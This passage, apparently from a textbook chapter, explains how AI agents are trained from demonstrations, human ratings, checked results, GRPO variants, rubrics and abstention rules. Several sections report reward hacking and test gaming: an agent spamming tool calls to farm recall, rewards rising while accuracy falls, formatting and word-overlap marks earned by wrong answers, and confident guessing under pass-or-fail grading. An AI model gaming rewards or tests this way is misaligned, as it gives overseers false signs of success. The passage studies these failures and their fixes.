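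DAgger is tiring for human experts. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how robots oscillate when control keeps switching between the person and the policy, which makes it hard for the person to give good corrections. In HG-DAgger, a common variant, the person decides when to take over and hand back control. When the expert is a program or a stronger language model, the problem disappears, and step 3 takes only computing time.

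### When copying errors do not compound

Many researchers concluded from the T² bound that plain copying suits only short tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the conclusion fails under four conditions:

- The agent's network is able to represent the expert's policy.
- The same parameters choose the action at every step, so an example from one step also helps with the others.
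- Training raises the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, as it does for language models.
- The total reward for an attempt stays within a fixed range R, however long the attempt is.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between expert and copier is then at most about

R · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the agent could have ended up with. The earlier analysis had an extra factor of T. For a task of 100 steps, it called for 100 times as many demonstrations to guarantee the same result.

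The T² bound is still correct. It starts from an average error rate per step and assumes the errors fall where they do the most harm. Foster and colleagues instead bounded the chance that the copier departs from the expert anywhere in the attempt. The log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole recording, so this kind of training fits whole attempts. The chance of a departure therefore shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. If it falls to 1%, a copier on a 100-step task worth 100 points loses at most 1 point on average, even if every departure loses all 100. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copier and expert stayed level or narrowed slightly as the tasks got longer. Small language-generation tests showed a similar but less clear pattern.

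Real tasks often don't meet these conditions. An expert may see more than the agent does. The Mario expert, for example, was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the agent saw only features of the image. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that copying got much worse as tasks got longer when the agent could not represent the expert, and suggested that this mismatch may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of examples.

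Experts also make mistakes. If a demonstrator makes a random error on 1% of steps, about 37% of 100-step recordings are free of errors, but only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps is. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that an agent that only copies recordings may need a number of them that grows exponentially with their length to learn what the expert intended to do, without the mistakes. If the agent can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the number grows only with roughly the square of the length.

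Robots that learn by copying have the further problem that small errors can grow quickly, because their actions are quantities such as angles and forces, not choices from a list. An error of one millimetre that doubles at every step exceeds a metre after ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look harmless, and that plain copying avoids this if the expert's recordings are varied enough. Recordings in which the expert drifts off course and recovers may therefore be more useful than flawless ones.

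Many robot policies now predict several actions at once, which is called action chunking. With chunks of five, a 100-step task takes 20 decisions instead of 100. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that a policy that decides at every step but works from an older observation reduces compounding error as much as chunking does. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation for why chunking helps, which is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances to drift.

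### Human ratings

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate well but easy to judge, so people can rate the agent's replies instead of writing examples. Developers usually ask raters for comparisons rather than scores, because raters use scales differently and one person's 7 may be another's 5. The agent writes two or more replies to a prompt, a person picks the best one, and the reward model learns from many such choices how to score replies.

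The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking competitors by the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If reply A scores 2.0 and reply B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%, that a person will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.46 and the adjustment is larger. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both does not change the probabilities.

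Two experiments at OpenAI made the method standard. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. In the 2022 InstructGPT experiment, raters preferred the replies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's replies about 85% of the time. The original GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so part of that margin came from InstructGPT's imitation stage.

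Human ratings are slow to collect and noisy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Raters also reward what they can see, so they can prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one if nobody checks. The reward model then adds its own errors, and long training can teach the AI to exploit them.

Some developers skip the reward model. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy is the reference model tilted towards high rewards, and that formula can be turned round to give the reward:

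r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) term is the same for both and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The remaining terms involve only probabilities that the two models can compute, so the software can train the policy directly on the comparisons. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs less computation, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of replies rather than from new attempts.

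By 2026 human ratings had become one stage of training among several, used mainly for qualities that a program cannot test, such as tone and helpfulness. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) says that imitation usually teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgement. Models have also taken over much of the rating. Another language model did most of the judging for Tülu 3's preference pairs, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both methods, treats automated preferences as a normal source of reward alongside human ones. People still write the standards that these models apply, and they check samples of the verdicts.

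### Checked results

A program can score an attempt without anyone looking at it, and it applies the same standard to the first attempt and the hundred-millionth. Tasks that allow this have a few things in common:

- The result comes in a form that software can read, such as a number, a file or a final board position.
- Somebody has a known answer or can write a test. The test can be much easier than the task: a proof checker can verify a proof that took years to find.
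- Checking is cheap enough to repeat for every attempt.
- Passing the test nearly always means that the agent has done the task.

Checked results work well for board games, mathematics problems with a single final answer, machine-checked proofs and many programming tasks. For example, SWE-Gym, a training set of real software problems, comes with tests that run on the agent's code. Checked results don't suit most everyday writing, such as condolence letters, because there is no answer key to check it against.

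Training on checked results teaches an agent to complete the task by any method that passes the tests. Nobody has to know a good method beforehand, so the agent's skill isn't limited to that of a demonstrator. The effort goes into writing the tests and generating the attempts.

The last condition causes the most trouble, because a test checks only what its author thought of. A model can solve a problem correctly but score 0 because it didn't mark its final answer in the required format. It can also score well for the wrong reasons. Verma mentions a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

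### How much information each signal carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score therefore carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. It carries less when the result is easy to predict:

| Chance that the attempt passes | Information in the result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
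| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

A single human comparison of two replies also gives at most one bit of information. Ranking nine replies from best to worst can give up to about 18 bits, since there are 362,880 possible orders.

A demonstration gives a model far more information than a pass-or-fail score. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, estimates that even a well-trained language model gets about 3 bits from each new token of text. At that rate, a written solution of 10,000 tokens provides about 30,000 bits. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for an attempt of any length, and attempts at long agent tasks can run to a million tokens.

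Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this complaint in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He described a model that tries a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets three answers right. Training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the mistaken steps. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" and said a person would instead review the solution and work out which parts went well. He also said that imitation, the earlier method, was much worse.

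Ord acknowledges in the essay that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in a text is worthless for any given task. For example, a demonstration's 30,000 bits include the author's choice between "thus" and "so". He guessed that the low information rate makes reward-trained models narrow, with great skill at the tasks in their training but fewer unexpected skills elsewhere.

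*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, reports that reward training can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, and that imitating the model's own successful attempts works less well, even though it supplies a signal on every token. The post suggests this is because all the information in a reward concerns success, while most of the information in a text concerns details that do not affect it.

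An experiment in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It compared reward training with imitation of written solutions on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training changed only a handful of numbers added to a frozen model with about 7.6 billion parameters.

| Numbers that training could change | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after imitation |
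|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Whatever the model learned from its rewards fitted into thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. But the result probably depends as much on the model as on the method. Morris and colleagues report that another evaluation put the same model at 88% on this test without this training, so part of the gain may have come from learning what the test required. They also note that the earlier training of models in this family may have included similar problems.

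Karpathy's description of the method is accurate, but a small amount of information can be enough when the model is already close to the required skill. The blog post also accepts that rewards carry far too little information to teach a model something like language from nothing.

### Why reward training usually starts from demonstrations

An agent that never succeeds learns nothing from its scores, which researchers call the *cold-start problem*. The problem gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. If demonstrations raise its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds on about 12% of attempts, which gives reward training successes to reinforce.

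Training that compares several attempts at the same problem needs at least one success and one failure among them. With eight attempts per problem, this happens for 99% of problems if the agent's success rate is 50%, for 34% if it is 5%, and for less than 1% if it is 0.1%. Computing time spent on the other problems is wasted. For this reason, one of the reward-trained models in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a 2026 comparison by Li, Qiang and colleagues, used only 293 problems of moderate difficulty, while the other methods used 2,338.

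When an agent succeeds too rarely to learn from reward, developers usually start with demonstrations, which only need to make it good enough to succeed occasionally. Developers of language models often add mid-training, which continues text prediction on material that resembles the later tasks, such as records of agents using tools. Other developers give partial credit, begin with easier problems, or start the agent partway through a correct solution and let it finish. Jiang and colleagues describe several methods of starting partway, in which the model imitates the opening of an expert's answer and receives a reward for its own ending.

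Some tasks have no cold-start problem. In noughts and crosses, two random players finish a game within nine moves and one of them usually wins, so an agent can learn from results alone.

### Scoring every step of the agent's own attempts

*On-policy distillation* gives an agent detailed guidance, as demonstrations do, but about situations the agent has reached itself rather than someone else's. Rewards also concern the agent's own situations but give very little guidance. In on-policy distillation, the agent, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, called the teacher, computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Thinking Machines compares the method with chess software that grades each of a player's moves from "blunder" to "brilliant".

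In the update rule, the advantage of each token becomes

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

where both models see the same text up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3, and the token becomes much less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is +0.7.

Thinking Machines shows a student model's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated the question as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. Scoring with the teacher model's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from what came before. A pass-or-fail score would have penalised every token equally.

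On-policy distillation can take much less computing time than reward training. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models. They started with a model trained by imitation that scored 55% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reward training raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between the two final scores is about two problems, which is weaker evidence than the gap in computing time. The 1,800 hours exclude training the teacher, which has to be done first.

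On-policy distillation makes the student model more like the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that, even when the teacher scores higher on tests, the method works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student has not already met in training.

The cold-start problem returns in a new form on long tasks. Li and colleagues point out that a weak student's attempts often fail early, so the teacher spends its effort scoring what comes after the failure. On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the owners of closed models may not release. Li and colleagues therefore returned to DAgger. Student and teacher take turns at random within one attempt at a software problem, the teacher supplies the right action at every turn, and the teacher's share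 of the turns shrinks as training goes on. A student with 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, compared with 26.2% for on-policy distillation. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3%, compared with 23.4%.

According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the developers of models including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it. On-policy distillation suits developers who have a strong model and want a smaller one, or who have trained several specialist models and want to combine them.

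### Matching the signal to the task

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. A person can demonstrate the whole task by guiding the arm. A program can check the last part, because a camera can measure where the cup ended up. Washing is harder to check, because the robot can make all the right movements and still leave the cup dirty, and somebody would have to define and measure "clean".

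Real attempts also take time, wear out equipment and need someone to reset the scene, and a failed one may break the cup. At one minute each, 100,000 attempts would take a single robot 69 days of continuous work, and the 100 million that Reflection generated for Beam would take about 190 years. It therefore makes sense to train this robot first on demonstrations, then on corrections of its own mistakes. Reward training makes sense for the placing, preferably in simulation first, and people can judge the washing by comparing videos.

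| Task | Signal to use | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot washing and placing a cup | Demonstrations, then corrections; a checked result for the placing | Easy to show, expensive to attempt | Drift into situations that nobody demonstrated |
| Tone and helpfulness of a chatbot | A few demonstrations, then human ratings | Easier to judge than to define | Replies that please raters but are wrong |
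| Mathematics with a known answer | Demonstrations until some attempts succeed, then checked results | Cheap and consistent to check | Right answers from bad reasoning |
| Repairing software | A stronger model's help on the agent's own attempts, then tests | Long attempts that a weak agent rarely completes | Code that passes incomplete tests |
| Giving a small model a large one's skill | On-policy distillation | The teacher can score every step | The student inherits the teacher's errors |
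| Simple board game | Checked results from the start | Even random play produces wins | Slow learning, because the result does not identify the bad move |

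## Setting the grading scheme

Whether the grader is a program, a person or a model, somebody has to decide how it awards marks. Teachers make similar decisions when they grade on a curve, give marks for showing working or deduct points for wrong guesses. Reward training uses the marks to calculate the advantage, so they determine which answers become more likely and by how much.

### Scoring answers against each other

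*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for R1, estimates the score to expect on a question by having the model answer it several times. The advantage of each answer is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict the expected score, and Verma estimates that this saves nearly half of the memory used in a training run.

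Suppose the model writes eight answers, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
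| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

This is grading on a curve, with a separate curve for every question. The rarer result always gets the larger push. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

Questions that are too easy therefore waste as much computing time as questions that are too hard, and which questions are useful changes as the model improves. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, about two-thirds of its groups of eight answers will contain only correct ones.

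Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 81.7% to 93.0% in the first 50 steps and to 94.6% by step 100. The next 150 steps added about 0.2 points, and Verma concluded that the run should have stopped earlier.

A training run on hard problems can look broken when it is not. Verma also describes a 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics, where reward and loss were both zero in about 70% of the steps because every answer in every group was wrong. Verma had drafted an order to stop the run before rereading the other steps, where the average reward was 0.48 and the model was learning steadily.

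Verma advises logging the share of groups in which every answer is right separately from the share in which every answer is wrong, because the first calls for harder questions and the second for easier ones. A model that gets each question right half the time has plenty to learn from, but its average reward is the same as that of a model that always gets half the questions right and always fails the rest. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, automatically discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong and draws more until the batch is full of mixed groups, which means generating answers that it never uses.

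### What Dr. GRPO changes

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed leaving out this step, in a version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean. With two right answers out of eight, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. With seven right, the wrong answer gets −0.875, instead of the −2.65 it would get with the division.

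The division doubles the advantages when half the answers are right and triples them when seven of eight are. With one right answer in a hundred, it multiplies them by ten. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect for large groups. If p is the model's success rate on a question, Dr. GRPO raises the average of p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement is the slope of that curve:

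w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%, so in GRPO a small gain on a very hard question counts five times as much as the same gain on a question with a 50% success rate. The extra weight on hard questions might be welcome, but the weight is also about 10 at 99%, where there is hardly anything left to learn. With enough training, both methods would end with every question solved, but they differ in which questions they emphasize along the way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that dividing by a very small spread can make the updates unstable.

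Dr. GRPO also removes a bias towards long wrong answers. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.0058 and each token of a 1,000-token answer only −0.00058. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this bias may account for part of the steady growth in answer length during R1-Zero's training, which many people had attributed to the model learning to think for longer. The third change, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is to drop the KL penalty.

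One distortion remains after all this. Without division by the standard deviation, the measured advantage of a right answer is too low on very hard questions and too high on very easy ones. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, a right answer is 0.99 better than expected. But the question affects training only when at least one of the eight answers is right, which makes the group's mean at least 0.125 and the measured advantage at most 0.875. If the model gets a question right 99% of the time, a right answer is 0.01 better than expected, but its measured advantage is at least 0.125, because the question affects training only when at least one answer is wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it.

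### The final answer or every step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, so the crossing-out would earn full marks and become more likely. A *process reward* depends on each step, as when a teacher gives marks for working, so the crossing-out would count as a mistake.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using the word problems of GSM8K. The share of wrong final answers was about the same, and outcome feedback needed much less labelling. Getting the reasoning right required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to approximate it. The best results cut wrong final answers from 16.8%, the previous record,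 to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a faulty step fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The researchers then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and had different graders pick the best.

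| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The most common final answer | 69.6% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |

The problems were harder than in DeepMind's study and there were far more labels, and either difference could explain the different conclusion. Lightman and colleagues also used their graders only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A grader that chooses well from a fixed set can still go wrong when a model adapts to it over thousands of updates.

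DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists process rewards among the approaches that didn't work out. According to the report, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step is right, and the model can learn to exploit a learned step-grader. DeepSeek instead based R1's rewards on final answers, and most developers of reasoning models followed.

Automatic labelling of steps also proved less reliable than hoped. A popular method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that graders trained on these labels did worse than graders trained on the judgements of people or of another language model. A model can recover from a bad step or go wrong after a good one, so the count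 is an unreliable measure of whether the step was right.

In a newer experiment, *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared grading by a program with grading by learned reward models. They trained agents to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools in sequence, for instance to look up a compound's identifier and then use it to get the molecular weight. Each question came with a correct sequence of calls, and a program scored the agent by comparing its calls with that sequence. The other system searched through possible sequences with the help of two reward models, one for steps and one for answers. The agents trained with the program's scores chose tools more accurately with both of the base models tested, scoring 95.8 against 90.8 and 95.9 against 92.5 out of 100. They got more final answers right with one base model (68.5% against 67.3%) but fewer with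 the other (64.0% against 72.3%).

So a step-by-step reward needs no learned grader if somebody has written down the right steps. But the reward in this experiment never covered the final answer, which may have hurt the accuracy of the agent built on the second base model. After imitation alone, that agent answered 69.5% of the questions correctly. Reward training then improved its choice of tools but lowered its accuracy to 64.0%. The test has 200 questions, so the drop is 11 answers and could be partly chance.

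The working must still be graded when it is what the task asks for, as with a mathematical proof, which has no final number to compare with an answer key. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a grader to read entire proofs and award 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The model trained using this grader's scores earned 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with a great deal of computing time per problem. A proof checker can do the grading only when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean.

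### When partial credit helps

Partial credit lets a model learn from a set of wrong answers, provided that some are less wrong than others. Suppose a question needs three tool calls and all eight attempts at it fail. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the model learns nothing from them. If each correct call instead earns a third of a point, five attempts might score 0, two 1/3 and one 2/3. The mean is then 0.17, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71, +0.71 and +2.12 respectively. Training makes the partly correct attempts more likely and reinforces the best one most strongly.

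If all eight attempts score 0 even with partial credit, the run still makes no progress. One of Verma's first runs earned a reward of exactly 0 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. Training began to progress after Verma switched to an easier task and gradually raised the difficulty.

A model may learn to collect the partial marks without completing the task. Dariani and colleagues tested this on their chemistry agent, without first training it by imitation. One version of the reward counted only *recall*, the share of the correct calls that the agent made. It took nothing off for extra calls, so the surest way to score well was to call everything. The trained agent reached 98% recall by making 18.3 calls per question, about half of them repeats, when the correct sequences averaged 3.15. In 97% of attempts it used up its budget without giving an answer.

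The repair was to count *precision* as well, which is the share of the agent's calls that were correct. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that makes 18 calls, including the three it needs, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29, compared with 1 for an agent that makes only those three calls. When trained on F1, the agent averaged 3.06 calls per question and always finished.

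F1 isn't a safe reward for every task, though. To reward a search agent that answered questions in words, Verma used an F1 score based on the words its answers shared with the correct ones. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This can happen because wrong answers can earn partial credit. For example, if the correct answer is "Charles Darwin", "Charles Dickens" gets one of two words right and scores 0.5. Extra tool calls nearly always make a sequence worse, but sharing a word with the correct answer doesn't necessarily bring an answer closer to the truth.

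Marks for presentation go wrong in the same way. If neat formatting earns 0.2 and a correct answer earns another 0.8, a model that can't yet solve the problems will learn to format its answers and then stop improving. Verma's remedy is to multiply the marks instead of adding them, so formatting earns nothing unless the answer is right.

### Mark schemes and model judges

An essay or a piece of medical advice has neither an answer key nor a list of correct steps. Asking a language model to rate it out of ten is quick, but the rating may depend on whatever happens to impress the judge. A *rubric* narrows the question down, as an examiner's mark scheme does. It lists separate things that a good answer should contain or avoid, each with a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one:

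reward = (weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

For a question about taking ibuprofen with a stomach ulcer, a rubric might give 1.0 for warning against it, 0.7 for suggesting an alternative and 0.3 for explaining the risk. An answer that warns and explains but suggests no alternative earns 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. One risk of this partial credit is that an answer can earn marks by meeting a criterion without being useful.

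Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Language models wrote a separate rubric for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer, and a judging model applied the rubrics while a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Compared with training that used a judge's single overall rating and no rubric, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a baseline of 30% would rise to about 39% on HealthBench and 32% on GPQA Diamond.

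HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model judge, so part of the larger gain may come from training on the kind of marking the test uses. The gain was much smaller on GPQA, which has an answer key. The best method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead of using the formula above. This suggests that fixed weights miss something a good judge can take into account.

Model judges can be more accurate than programs even on short factual answers, because a program takes wording literally. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked both against carefully made labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. The judging model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, and a program that matched answers against a list of accepted ones agreed with 83.8%. Dariani and colleagues had similar trouble with a reward for repeating the tools' results in the final answer.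 Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value. The agent trained on this reward was the least stable of those they tried.

GRPO amplifies small inconsistencies in a judge's scores. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge happens to give seven of them 0.60 and one 0.65. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer scored 0.65 gets +2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones would get. Without the division, it would get +0.04.

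### Wrong answers and blanks

Pass-or-fail marking gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a large part of why language models confidently state falsehoods. A guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. The paper examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine used pass-or-fail marking and gave no credit for "I don't know".

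Their argument is about the tests that developers compete on, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. If a model answers "I don't know" seven times out of eight and makes one lucky guess, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of +2.65 and each honest answer −0.38.

Kalai and colleagues propose to print the marking rule in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model with a chance q of being right then expects

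q × 1 − (1 − q) × 3 = 4q − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if q is above 75%. The same calculation works for any threshold:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

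A blank scores 0 in every row, so the model should answer wherever the figure is positive. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have worked like this. Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty were hidden, a model that often left blanks and one that rarely did would each score higher on some tests, and neither would be better in general.

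*Beyond Binary Rewards* instead has the model always answer and state how confident it is. The reward drops by the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the model has a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% lowers the reward by 0.57 points on average, while claiming 30% lowers it by 0.21, the smallest possible average loss. Models trained this way became more accurate and better at judging their own confidence.

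### Whether models follow the stated rule

Early attempts to train one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt gave had failed. The model gave the same answers at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to GRPO's division. Take a group with six right answers, two wrong ones and no blanks:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | With division: right / wrong | Without division: right / wrong |
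|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.5 / −1.5 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +1.0 / −3.0 |
| 90% | 9 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +2.5 / −7.5 |

With the division, the size of the penalty for an error affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and blanks, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. In all other groups, the advantages are the same whether an error loses 1 point or 9.

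Removing the division brings the penalty back, but then questions with high thresholds dominate the updates. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrank all the rewards for those questions during training. By the end, a right answer at a 90% threshold received a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one received −0.9. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when the model should answer.

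The method made a 4-billion-parameter model more careful at higher thresholds. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, which still fell short of the 90% stated in the prompt. Models trained by three other methods hardly changed as the threshold rose.

Models without such training do much worse. Moon gave the rule to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the penalty for a mistake. Telling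 them how likely their answer was to be right barely helped.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models, all four declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored lower than it would have by leaving every question blank.

A penalty makes it worthwhile for a model to know how reliable it is, but it doesn't supply that knowledge, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes. Moon also tried having a program decide whether to submit the model's answer. The program used questions with known answers to convert the model's own estimate that it was right into a probability, and let the answer through only if that probability passed the threshold. This guaranteed fewer answers at higher thresholds. At a 50% threshold, it also scored better than letting the model choose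 to leave a blank. But when Moon set the program up on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another with more obscure subjects, it let through 29% of the answers at a 75% threshold, and so many were wrong that leaving every question blank would have scored higher.

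## Letting an agent teach itself

Board games avoid most of these grading problems, because the rules settle who won. They also let an agent do without human examples altogether. In *self-play*, one agent plays both sides of a game and learns from the results:

1. The agent starts with random parameters, so its first moves are random.
2. It plays a game against a copy of itself, and the same policy chooses the moves for both sides.
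3. The rules decide the winner, which supplies the reward.
4. The software adjusts the agent to favour the kind of play that led to wins.
5. The adjusted agent plays the next game against a copy that has changed in the same way.

Samuel's checkers program learned partly by self-play in the 1950s. Two later projects give better evidence about this method because in both, researchers trained the same kind of network twice, once by self-play and once on human moves.

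### Backgammon, taught both ways

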